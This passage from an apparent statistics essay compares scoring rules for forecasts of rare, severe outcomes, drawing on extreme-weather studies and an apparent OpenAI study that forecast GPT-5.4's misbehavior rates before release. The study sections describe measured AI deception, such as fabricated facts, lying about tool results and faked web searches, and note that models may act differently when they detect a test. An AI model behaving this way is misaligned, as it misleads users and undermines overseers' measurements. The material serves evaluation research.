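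In the threshold-weighted CRPS, by contrast, the judge can make w(z) rise as steeply as they like. The weight on severe outcomes may need to be large. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, 13.68% of tasks had a severity of 1 or more and 0.063% had a severity of 3 or more. A forecaster who knew both rates would have a Brier score of 0.118 on whether a task reaches severity 1 and 0.00063 on whether it reaches severity 3. The severity-3 question would need about 190 times as much weight to contribute equally to this forecaster's loss.

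Even then, the threshold-weighted CRPS penalizes underestimates very lightly, because it consists of Brier scores. Giving more weight to severe outcomes is therefore a separate choice from giving more weight to errors in small probabilities. In the example of lost work, the tenfold overestimate adds 43.7 to the total loss, while the tenfold underestimate adds 0.44. A forecaster who called severe damage impossible would lose 0.54 more than one who gave the true probabilities.

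A judge who wants to do both can replace the squared error at each damage level with the log loss. Lerch and colleagues call the result the threshold-weighted continuous ranked logarithmic score. With the same weights, the overestimate then adds 492 and the underestimate adds 98, a ratio of 5 instead of 100.

The choice of unit for damage can also change the weights without anyone noticing. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) shows that the threshold-weighted CRPS is the ordinary CRPS applied to transformed damage values. In the example, the transformation raises every loss below five hours to five hours and leaves larger losses unchanged. In general, the slope of the transformation at each damage level is the weight at that level.

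Scoring the logarithm of damage is therefore the same as giving each level z a weight of 1/z. The range from $1,000 to $10,000 then gets as much total weight as the range from $100,000 to $1,000,000, which covers 100 times as many dollars. A judge who takes logarithms reduces the weight on the worst cases, even though logarithms are a natural way to handle damage that varies over several powers of ten.

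Forecasters who give only an average amount of damage are harder to score this way. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasize extreme outcomes when each forecast is a single number. Taggart later found one. It splits the squared error into a part for low values and a part for high values, and each part rewards an honest forecast of the average. But the method helps little when damage is rare. In the example, the true average is 0.21 hours, and every forecast below the five-hour threshold gets the same score on the part for high values.

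### Yes/no outcomes have no tail

If the judge records only whether harm occurred, the repaired rules have no degrees of severity to weight. The conditional likelihood score is zero for every forecaster, because harm is the only outcome in the severe group and so has a conditional probability of 1. The censored likelihood score becomes the ordinary log score, and the threshold-weighted CRPS becomes the Brier score multiplied by a constant.

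Holzmann and Klar also give a general repair for multiplied scores, and it does affect yes/no forecasts. The judge uses the weight a to adjust a forecast of p to ap/(ap + 1 − p), scores the adjusted forecast, and multiplies the loss by a if harm occurs. The adjustment turns the true probability into the forecast that minimizes the expected multiplied loss, so forecasters do best by reporting the true probability.

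For a yes/no event, however, the result is another way of weighting probabilities. Applied to the log score, the repair gives each decision threshold c the weight

w(c) = a/(c(1 − c)(1 + (a − 1)c))

At thresholds well below 1/a, this weight behaves like the log score's, and at small thresholds well above 1/a, it behaves like the ratio score's. With a = 10,000 in the running example, the low forecaster's excess loss is 3.24 and the high forecaster's is 3.25, which may appeal to a judge who wants to penalize the two errors alike. But the rule still scores a deleted draft and a lost backup the same, because nobody has recorded the difference.

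### Merging the outcomes that don't matter

de Punder and colleagues extended the censored likelihood idea to other scores. The judge merges all outcomes outside the region of interest into one, adds up their forecast probabilities, and applies any strictly proper rule to the shorter list. The true probabilities of the remaining outcomes then have the lowest expected loss, and no forecast that gets any of them wrong does as well.

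They illustrate this with a vase of six balls: one silver, two orange and three blue. Jim wins a car if he draws the silver ball. He believes there are one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam believes there are two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam's forecast is better under the log score, with an excess loss of 0.12 to Jim's 0.32. If Jim merges orange and blue into "no car", his excess loss falls to zero and Pam's to 0.07. Pam's forecast scored better before the merge only because she knew the number of blue balls, which doesn't affect Jim's chance of winning the car.

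A judge of AI agents could likewise merge complying, refusing and asking for clarification into one category while keeping sabotage separate from data theft. This works with both the Brier score and the log score. Holzmann and Klar's method of adding a yes/no score is also proper, but the judge must choose which score to add. De Punder and colleagues point out that when outcomes rarely fall in the region of interest, an added log score can dominate a squared-error score for the outcomes within it.

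The region can have a gradual boundary. In the censored likelihood score, Diks and colleagues allow a weight between 0 and 1 for each outcome. If a judge gives severity 2 a weight of 0.3, a severity-2 outcome gets 30% of the loss for a severe case and 70% of the loss for a mild one. The forecast probability T includes severity 2 at the same 30% weight, which keeps the rule proper.

An incident can cause several kinds of harm, such as six hours of wasted work and 60 exposed customer records, neither of which is extreme alone. Allen and colleagues designed their scores for such combinations, and their main example is flooding caused by several days of moderate rain. The judge defines the dangerous combinations and moves every other outcome to a single reference point. The score is the average distance between the forecast's possible outcomes and the actual one, minus half the average distance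 between two outcomes drawn from the forecast. Because each distance combines hours and records, the judge has to decide how many exposed records are as bad as an hour of lost work.

Allen and colleagues also warn that scores based on conditional distributions can be undefined when a forecast consists of a limited number of simulated outcomes. If none of the outcomes falls in the severe range, there is no distribution of severe outcomes to score. This would happen if someone forecast severity-4 cases using the raw frequencies from OpenAI's 54,218 simulated tasks, which included no such cases. The censored likelihood score would be defined but infinite if a severity-4 case appeared later, while the threshold-weighted CRPS would stay finite.

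Merging outcomes also helps with forecasts of when a harm will first occur. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) applies de Punder and colleagues' theorem to records that stop at a fixed date. If a company monitors an agent for 90 days, the judge merges every later date into "not yet". A forecaster loses −ln f(t) if the first incident comes on day t, and minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of "not yet" if there is no incident in the 90 days. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) notes that this kind of score can assess forecasts only up to the cutoff, so two forecasts that agree up to day 90 get the same score however much they differ about day 91.

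## Does tail weighting help? Evidence from extreme-weather forecasting

A proper weighted score can still be worse than an ordinary one at identifying the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighting helps much, because in their simulations weighted scores did not consistently pick the better forecast more often than ordinary scores computed on all cases. Holzmann and Klar reply that weighting reveals skill at forecasting extremes that an ordinary score can miss.

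Weather services are the best place to test these claims because they forecast for thousands of places every day, see the outcomes within days, and have decades of measurements that show what counts as extreme. For 2022 alone, Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 cases of record-breaking heat on a worldwide grid of land locations. No AI developer has nearly that many confirmed cases of severe AI misbehavior.

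### What weighting does to a statistical test

Lerch and colleagues first repeated an experiment by Diks and colleagues. They drew observations from a bell curve, then used the Diebold–Mariano test to compare a forecast of that same curve with a forecast of a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. With weighted scores, the test favored the true forecast more often as the threshold for the tail became more extreme.

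This result is weaker evidence for weighting than it looks, because the sample also grew as the threshold moved outward, so that about five observations were always expected beyond it. That requires 10 observations when the threshold is at the average and about 3,700 when it is three standard deviations below. Lerch and colleagues found that, on the same samples, the ordinary log score was competitive with the weighted scores in two-sided tests and much more powerful in one-sided tests with extreme thresholds.

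That comparison suits the log score, because one of the forecasts is exactly true. Lerch and colleagues therefore designed another experiment in which both forecasts were wrong. The true distribution was either a bell curve or a distribution with a heavier upper tail. One forecast was an equal blend of the two, and the other was whichever of the two was not true. The blend is the better forecast under any proper rule. Each test had 100 observations.

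When the bell curve was true, weighting seemed to help. As the threshold rose, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favored the blend over the heavy-tailed forecast more often. When the heavy-tailed distribution was true, the blend was a better forecast than the bell curve, but the rate at which the same scores favored the blend fell toward zero at high thresholds, and they increasingly favored the bell curve.

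The reason is that when no observation exceeds the threshold, these scores depend only on how much probability each forecast put above it, and the forecast that put less there wins. In a sample of 100 from the heavy-tailed distribution, nothing exceeds 3 about 13% of the time, and nothing exceeds 4 about 44% of the time. Lerch and colleagues suspect that weighting did well in the first case partly because the better forecast happened to have the lighter tail. Scoring forecasts of severe AI behavior on a small test will have the same problem.

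Their case study compared four statistical models' forecasts of US economic growth and inflation in each of the 106 quarters from early 1985 to mid-2011. Two models used only the past values of the quantity being forecast, and two also used other economic variables. In one model of each kind, the parameters and volatility could change over time. The table shows the scores for forecasts of current-quarter inflation, and lower scores are better. The extreme quarters are those with inflation above 0.98%, about a tenth of the total.

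| Model | CRPS, all quarters | CRPS, extreme quarters only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own past values | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Own past values, changing volatility | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Several variables | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
| Several variables, changing volatility | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

Scoring only the extreme quarters puts the worst model first and the best model third. It also makes all four models look better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is hard to believe. The weighted score avoids both problems and ranks the models as the ordinary CRPS does. The best model's lead over the simplest one grows from 14% under the ordinary score to 31% under the weighted score. However, the evidence for differences between models is generally weaker under the weighted score, probably because about 11 quarters determine most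 of the result.

### When weighting gains power

Holzmann and Klar argue that these simulations leave out the situation in which weighting is useful. If one forecast is good in the tail and poor elsewhere, and another is the reverse, the two can get the same ordinary score. In Lerch and colleagues' second experiment, all the forecasts were correct in the lower half, so ignoring that half could not help.

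Holzmann and Klar simulated the missing case, again with 100 observations from a bell curve. One forecast was correct above zero but had too heavy a lower tail. The other was its mirror image, with too heavy an upper tail. Tests with ordinary scores favored the first forecast in about 2.5% of samples, as often as expected by chance. Tests based only on high outcomes favored it more often. With the conditional likelihood score, though, this advantage disappeared at very high thresholds because too few observations were left above them.

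They also proved that no other weighted score that ignores the shape of the forecast outside the region of interest gives a more powerful test than the censored likelihood score. This holds when the observations are independent, the test is one-sided, and one of the two forecasts is correct within the region.

Their analysis of share prices shows the effect in real data. They compared two models of Deutsche Bank's daily returns over 1,525 days, one with symmetric heavy tails and one with skewed tails. Under the ordinary log score, the test statistic was 0.39 in favor of the symmetric model, well short of the roughly 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Under the censored likelihood score for losses of at least 1%, it was 2.38 in favor of the skewed model, which is significant. But the bank's shares fell that much on 30% of days, so this "tail" contained more than 450 observations.

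The two papers are compatible. Weighting gains power when errors outside the region mask a difference inside it and enough cases fall inside the region to show that difference. The first condition is plausible for forecasts of AI behavior, since someone could predict rudeness well and sabotage badly, but the second is much harder to meet.

### Heavy rain and Swiss heat

Taggart, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, gives an example of two forecasting systems that perform equally well on average but differently at the extremes. In 10,000 simulated cases, system A makes small errors when the outcome is below 10 and large ones when it is above 10. System B's errors are about the same size whatever the outcome. The table uses Taggart's method to split the squared error at a threshold of 10.

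| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Part for values below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part for values above 10 | 3.53 | 1.36 |

The difference in total squared error is not statistically significant, but the differences in both parts are. System B is the better choice for someone who has to act only when the outcome is high, but the overall score does not show this.

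Taggart also applied the method to two years of real rainfall forecasts for Sydney. The weight was zero up to 35.8 mm of rain in a day, which is exceeded about 12 times a year, and rose to its full value at 42.2 mm, which is exceeded about six times a year. On heavy rain, one of the Bureau's two systems did better at forecasting a high percentile of rainfall one and two days ahead, but worse at forecasting a low percentile one day ahead. Two years would usually contain only about 24 days above 35.8 mm, so a few storms could determine which system scores better.

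*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) mentions a case in which a threshold-weighted squared error showed that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did.

A Swiss study shows how a weighted score can mislead. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) assessed forecasts of daily average temperature at 149 weather stations in the summers of 2014 to 2020, about 150,000 for each number of days ahead. It compared the Swiss weather service's computer model, a statistically corrected version of that model, and a "climatological" forecast based only on each station's temperatures over a 45-day window. For three-day forecasts, the last two columns of the table show a weighted score that emphasizes two of the service's heat-warning levels.

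| Forecast | CRPS, three days ahead | Three days at 25°C or more, not all reaching 27°C | Three days at 27°C or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatological | 2.37 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| Computer model | 1.07 | 0.016 | 0.0041 |
| Corrected model | 0.92 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |

Across all days, the climatological forecast scores by far the worst, but it scores best for the most dangerous heat. Heat at that level occurred in only 0.04% of cases, about 60 in 150,000. The climatological forecast gave it almost no chance, which was nearly always right, while the computer model predicted it too often. Like the Brier score, the weighted score barely penalizes a forecaster who gives a rare danger almost no chance. Allen, Bhend and colleagues still recommend the corrected forecasts for heat warnings. The climatological forecasts were worse at separating dangerous days from safe ones.

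### Checking whether the tail is calibrated

A judge can check whether each forecaster's probabilities for extreme events are correct, instead of comparing the forecasters' scores. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) splits this into two checks. The occurrence check divides the number of outcomes above a high threshold by the number the forecasts implied, which is the sum of their probabilities of exceeding it. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher ratio means the forecaster underestimated how often extreme events happen. The severity check takes only the outcomes above the threshold and compares how far they exceeded it with what the forecasts predicted.

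They tested the method on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. Two of the forecasting methods corrected the same computer model, but one assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution and the other assumed a generalized extreme value distribution, which statisticians designed for extremes. The logistic version scored about 1% better on CRPS but seriously underestimated heavy rain.

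The extreme value version was much better in the tail, though not perfect. In separate statistical tests of predicted severity and frequency, its severity failed at a threshold of 5 mm but passed easily at 15 mm, while its frequency passed at 5 mm and narrowly failed at 15 mm. Every other method failed both tests decisively at 10 and 15 mm.

A better scoring rule might not have prevented the problem. Allen, Koh and colleagues cite a proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, for any proper rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. They show that using several rules together doesn't help, and weighted rules have the same limitation.

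A mixture shows why this happens with the log score. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and a forecaster mixes 99.9% of that curve with 0.1% of a t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The forecast probability of any outcome is at least 99.9% of the true one, so the excess log loss is at most about 0.001. Yet the forecast gives outcomes beyond five standard deviations about 14 times their true probability. Mixing in less of the t distribution makes the excess loss even smaller, but far enough into the tail, the forecast still overstates the probability by an arbitrarily large factor.

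This result matters less for a scale with a few fixed levels of severity, because a strictly proper rule will eventually detect any error in the levels' probabilities. That can take a long time for rare levels, but the occurrence ratio is easy to calculate in the meantime. In the running example of 100 harm cases in a million responses, the ratio is 1 for the accurate forecaster, 100 for the low forecaster and 0.01 for the high forecaster. The ratio shows that both errors are hundredfold, whereas the log and Brier scores penalize them unequally.

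But the occurrence check can't replace a score, because a forecaster who always gives the overall rate passes it. The check also needs some extreme cases, since the ratio is zero for every forecaster if none occur.

### Yes/no warnings of rare events

Some forecasters issue warnings instead of probabilities. Lerch and colleagues note that standard measures for warnings become trivial as events get rarer. One example is the critical success index, which divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms.

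Suppose a forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events and catches half of the events that occur one time in 10. Suppose also that the share caught halves with each tenfold drop in frequency, because rarer events are harder to foresee. The critical success index then falls toward zero as events become rarer, although the forecaster still does far better than chance.

| Frequency of event | Events caught | Critical success index | Extremal dependence index |
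|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 1 in 100 | 25% | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.5% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

At 1 in 1,000, random warnings issued at the same rate would catch only 0.1% of events, so this forecaster catches 125 times as many. The index does not show this advantage because it compares correct warnings with all errors, and correct warnings decline faster than errors as events become rarer.

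Stephenson and colleagues proposed a measure in 2008 that doesn't vanish in this way, and Ferro and Stephenson published improved versions in 2011. One of these is the extremal dependence index in the last column. If H is the share of events that had a warning and F is the share of non-events that had one, the index is

(ln F − ln H)/(ln F + ln H)

The index is 0 when warnings are no more common before events than before non-events. As events get rarer, H and F typically both shrink as powers of the event's frequency. The ratio of their logarithms then approaches a constant, so the index settles at a value that reflects the forecaster's skill.

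A forecaster who warns often enough to catch every event scores a perfect 1 on the index, no matter how many of the warnings are false alarms. The judge should therefore also check that warnings are about as frequent as events. The judge could assess someone who flags particular tasks as likely to end in sabotage this way, but not a developer who publishes only an overall rate, since that amounts to warning about every response or about none.

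### AI weather models on record-breaking days

AI weather models have led meteorologists to debate how to score forecasts. These models learn from past weather instead of solving equations for the physics of the atmosphere, and they often outperform physics-based models on average. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether they also do better on extremes.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that the choice of score explains much of the disagreement. They compared three AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on the same forecasts from 2022. Each forecast was a single value of temperature or wind speed. A case counted as record-breaking if it went beyond anything seen at that place in that month between 1979 and 2017.

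When they scored only the cases in which a record occurred, the physics-based model generally came first for heat, cold and wind. When they scored all cases with Taggart's weighted squared error, the physics-based model did much worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. The table uses heat records to show why.

| Model | Records missed | Predicted records that didn't happen | Records predicted ÷ records observed | Share of weighted error from false alarms |
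|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 86% |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 31% |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 59% |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 19% |

The physics-based model predicted too many heat records and the AI models predicted too few. Scoring forecasts only when a record occurred ignores false alarms, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. The weighted squared error penalizes them heavily. The loss is 1 if the forecast is one degree below the record and the temperature turns out one degree above it, but 3 if the forecast is one degree above and the temperature one degree below. Biegert and colleagues warn that this rule may not suit people for whom a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm.

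They also used a method from *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), which converts each model's single values into calibrated probabilities before applying the threshold-weighted CRPS. This removes much of the effect of predicting too many or too few records, so it measures how good the forecasts could be after correction. The physics-based model no longer consistently had the best score, and Aurora scored best for heat records ten days ahead. When Biegert and colleagues split the weighted squared error into parts, they found that all the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and that most of the difference came from poor calibration.

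For these single-value forecasts, good average scores did hide a problem. Aurora had the most accurate temperature forecasts at longer lead times, yet it missed nearly three-quarters of heat records. Counting misses and false alarms revealed this problem, but the weighted squared error did not, since it generally ranked Aurora first.

Wessel and colleagues argue that the comparison is unfair. AI models trained on squared error predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely record-breaking, whereas the physics-based model produces one possible outcome. They instead compared forecasts that give probabilities, testing two AI systems against ECMWF's ensemble of 50 physics-based runs and a statistically corrected version of that ensemble. The table shows the results for heat three days ahead, with improvements measured relative to the uncorrected ensemble.

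| Forecast | Improvement in CRPS, all cases | Improvement in Brier score, records | Records observed ÷ records expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 25% | 24% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 17% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| Corrected ensemble | 14% | 14% | 0.72 |
| Uncorrected ensemble | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |

The AI systems were better both overall and on records, so the average scores did not hide poor forecasts of extremes here. The threshold-weighted CRPS led to the same conclusion. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every run in the uncorrected ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI systems. The tail check also showed that the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, which the ranking did not show.

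The ranking of the models could change with the reconstruction of the weather used to score them. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions for 2022, one with 795,818 heat records and the other with 622,799, and only 317,268 records appeared in both. The AI systems also performed well against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% to 19%.

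### What carries over to AI behavior

Some of these lessons are arithmetic, so they apply to forecasts on any subject. For example, a score that weights a region containing no cases favors the forecaster who gives that region the least probability.

The finding that forecasters who are better on average tend to be better on extremes is less likely to carry over to AI behavior. A record temperature is an extreme value of the same quantity that weather models predict every day, and the same atmosphere produces ordinary and record temperatures. Sabotage may share few causes with rude replies or careless mistakes, so someone could forecast everyday misbehavior very well and know nothing about sabotage. Holzmann and Klar's argument for weighting is strongest in that situation.

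Weather also has physical scales of severity, such as temperature, whereas OpenAI's severity scale depends on an automated monitor's judgment. If even two careful reconstructions of temperature share only about half of their records, two monitors could easily disagree about which cases are severe.

Forecasters of AI behavior also have a shorter record of past cases. The climate is warming slowly enough that measurements since 1979 still help define an extreme in 2022, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and a forecaster's success with one model may not continue with the next. Unlike a storm, an AI model may also act differently when it detects signs of a test. A proper score calculated from test results would then reward accurate forecasts of behavior in tests, which may be the wrong thing to predict.

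A study to settle the dispute for AI behavior would need forecasts from several teams before each of many model releases. Each team would give a probability for every level of severity, and these probabilities would have to vary from task to task. After each release, the judge would draw two random samples from real use, and people would check all the apparently severe cases and a random selection of the others. The judge would rank the teams on the first sample, using ordinary and weighted scores chosen in advance. The second sample would show which team's forecasts led to the best decisions about severe harm, judged at cost–loss ratios also fixed in advance. The better scoring rule would be the one that more often ranked that team first on the first sample.

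The size of the first sample should vary, because the two sides disagree about how it affects which rule works better. A rule weighted to match the decisions would have to do best with unlimited data, but an ordinary score might do better when there are few severe cases, because it uses evidence from milder ones. If severity-3 behavior occurred as often as in OpenAI's simulated tasks for GPT-6 Astra, a sample would need about 640,000 tasks to contain 400 such cases. The judge should also check whether the ranking from one release identifies the best team for the next, since a developer choosing whom to trust will only have scores from earlier models.

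## How the rules rank real forecasts of AI misbehavior

OpenAI's deployment-simulation study of June 2026 is a smaller version of that experiment. Williams and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, then measured the rates after its release. They compared one forecasting method with simple baselines instead of comparing several teams, but they published the forecasts and measured rates in enough detail for anyone to rescore the forecasts under other rules.

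### How the simulation works

The method tests a new model on real conversations with the model it will replace. To forecast GPT-5.4's behavior, the team took ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. AI graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of behavior, and the share they flagged became the forecast rate. The team later ran the same graders on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from the second and third weeks after release.

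Eleven of the 20 categories cover content such as harassment, extremism and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine mostly cover deception. In "fabricated facts", for example, the model presents something as true although its own written reasoning indicates otherwise. In "lying about tools", it misstates or invents a tool's results. GPT-5.4's measured rate was lowest for remarking in its reasoning that it was in a test (2.2 per 100,000 replies) and highest for fabricated facts (322.3 per 100,000).

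The simulated conversations use messages from real users, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations were tests, it classified 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests and 5.4% of the real ones, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. A forecast from simulation is therefore more likely to apply outside tests.

Simulation is harder when the model uses tools, since an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. In a separate trial with coding agents, the team had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original code and records of past tool use, an AI judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

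### What the team registered in advance

Before looking at the real rates, the team registered its forecasts and three hypotheses with the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans:

- Simulation forecasts better than assuming that each rate stays where it was for GPT-5.2.
- Simulation forecasts better than "challenging prompts", a standard OpenAI test built from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The team converted its results into rates by fitting a curve to past releases.
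- No new kind of misbehavior occurs in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

An audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. For the other two hypotheses, the team chose the log score, averaged over the graded replies.

The team subtracted the baseline's loss from the simulation's loss in each category and averaged the differences. To test whether the average could be due to chance, they flipped the signs of the differences in every possible combination. The p-value is the share of combinations that favor simulation at least as strongly as the real result does.

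Williams and colleagues care more about multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and the true rate divided by the smaller. A forecast of half the true rate and a forecast of double the true rate both have an error of 2. Most of the paper reports this measure because, in their view, being too high or too low by a large factor is what matters in practice. They used the log score for the hypothesis tests because multiplicative error doesn't lend itself to statistical testing.

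The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on April 20, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One had made the challenging-prompts baseline too weak. The other was a transcription error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table gives the results at each stage.

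| Forecasts | Categories won against previous rates | p-value | Categories won against challenging prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 11 of 20 | 0.642 | 7 of 9 | 0.135 |
| April | 12 of 20 | 0.199 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April, corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.657 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

In the uncorrected April results, simulation had a lower average log loss than the previous rates. Correcting the single mistyped rate was enough to make simulation's loss higher.

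### What the results support

The study doesn't support the claim that simulation beats the previous model's rates. The evidence that simulation beats challenging prompts is stronger (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say it isn't confirmatory because they corrected the challenging-prompts baseline after seeing the outcomes.

In the best-known result, simulation correctly predicted whether a category's real rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts. These figures cover only categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported both percentages but not the comparison with previous rates.

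The percentages come from 13 cases pooled over three releases, of which simulation predicted 12 correctly and the baseline 7. Only the four predictions for GPT-5.4 were blind to the outcomes. Three of the baseline's six failures were on extremism, where challenging prompts had produced no unsafe replies from any model and so couldn't predict a direction. Without extremism, simulation got 9 of 10 right and the baseline 7. The 13 cases also leave out the deception categories, because challenging prompts don't cover them. Over all 20 categories, simulation got the direction right for 84% of large changes.

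Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is also easier than predicting the rate itself. The team compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so any bias that affected both canceled out. A forecast of one model's rate still contains that bias. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0.

A high correlation between forecast and real rates is weaker evidence for simulation than it looks. Some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well. Over all three releases, simulation's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. On GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates as the forecast.

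The paper also notes that simulation beat the previous rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Selecting categories by how much they changed puts the previous rates at a disadvantage, because using them as a forecast amounts to predicting no change. Simulation beat them in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less.

The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, the fake web searches mentioned earlier. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0 per 100,000. The simulation-based forecast was a fall to 1.7, but the real rate rose to 35.2. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations, which isolates errors that come from the simulated environment. Most of the large errors came from that environment. The team suspects its sampling software, which differed from ChatGPT's, and has since fixed this. With a perfect environment, the largest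 error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

How bad the miss looks depends on the scoring rule. If the forecast had been too high by the same factor instead of too low, at about 730 per 100,000, its excess log loss would have been 8 times as large and its excess Brier loss about 430 times as large. Its excess loss under the ratio score would have been one-eighth as large.

### The same forecasts under other rules

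The log-loss differences here come from the paper, which contains no Brier or ratio scores. All other figures are newly calculated from the paper's published rates, taking GPT-5.4's measured rate as the true one.

The next table shows how much each category contributes to the comparison between simulation and previous rates under each rule. A category's share is the absolute difference between the two forecasts' losses, divided by the sum of these differences over all 20 categories. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

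| Category | Real rate | Simulation | Previous rate | Log share | Brier share | Ratio share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | 32% | 52% | 3% |
| Concealed uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 | 4% | 13% | 0.2% |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | 31% | 30% | 5% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 18% | 0.8% | 74% |
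| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.004% | 6% |
| Other 14 categories | | | | 12% | 4% | 11% |

Three common behaviors account for 95% of the difference in Brier score between the forecasts, and the 21-fold error on calculator hacking has little effect. The ratio score gives that one error more weight than everything else combined.

The next table shows simulation's total excess loss divided by that of the previous rates, so a number above 1 means the previous rates did better. It includes the rule with a power of 1.5, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

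| Rule | All 20 categories | Without calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Log | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| Power of 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 2.8 | 0.64 |

When all 20 categories are included, every rule ranks the previous rates above simulation. When calculator hacking is excluded, simulation still loses clearly under the Brier score, nearly ties under the log score, and wins under the two rules that put more weight on small probabilities. A judge shouldn't drop a category because a forecaster did badly on it, but the results without calculator hacking are useful to someone who believes the team has fixed the fault.

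Multiplicative error doesn't settle which forecast is better either, because the ranking depends on how the errors are averaged. The arithmetic mean over the 20 categories is 2.6 for simulation and 2.0 for the previous rates. By the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a single huge error, simulation is slightly better, at 1.75 to 1.80.

### Averaging over categories weights them by frequency

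Extremism is the clearest example of a category that the average hides. Its real rate rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and simulation predicted the increase but not its size. Yet under the log score, extremism makes up less than 0.5% of the comparison between forecasts, and sexual content involving minors makes up 0.14%.

This happens because, when a forecast is wrong by a given factor, the excess loss grows with the true rate under the log score and with the square of the true rate under the Brier score. Fabricated facts were 70 times as common as extremism, so being wrong by the same factor adds 70 times as much loss for fabricated facts under the log score, about 4,900 times as much under the Brier score, and the same amount under the ratio score.

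The average of a proper score over categories is still proper, so forecasters have no reason to misreport. But in a plain average of log or Brier scores, how much each category counts depends on how common the behavior is, while a release decision should also depend on how much harm the behavior does. Weighting the categories by severity, with weights the judge sets in advance, would correct this.

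Judges who can't agree on how severe each category is could at least divide each category's log loss by the previous model's rate. That rate is known before the release, so the score stays proper. In OpenAI's data, this raises extremism's share of the score to about 14% and lowers that of fabricated facts to about 4%. Calculator hacking's share rises to about half, but that at least reflects how far off the forecast was.

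Frequency weighting also weakens the statistical test. Fabricating facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for 81% of the comparison under the log score. The test nominally has 20 observations, but its result depends mostly on the signs of the score differences for those three behaviors.

### Why multiplicative error isn't proper

Multiplicative error rewards false reports when a behavior is rare enough that the sample may contain few cases or none. It still seems like a natural measure for rare harms, because it treats a hundredfold error the same however rare the behavior is.

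If the sample contains no cases, the measured rate is zero and the error of any positive forecast is infinite. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing, which turns K cases in N replies into a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1), so a sample with no cases counts as having half a case.

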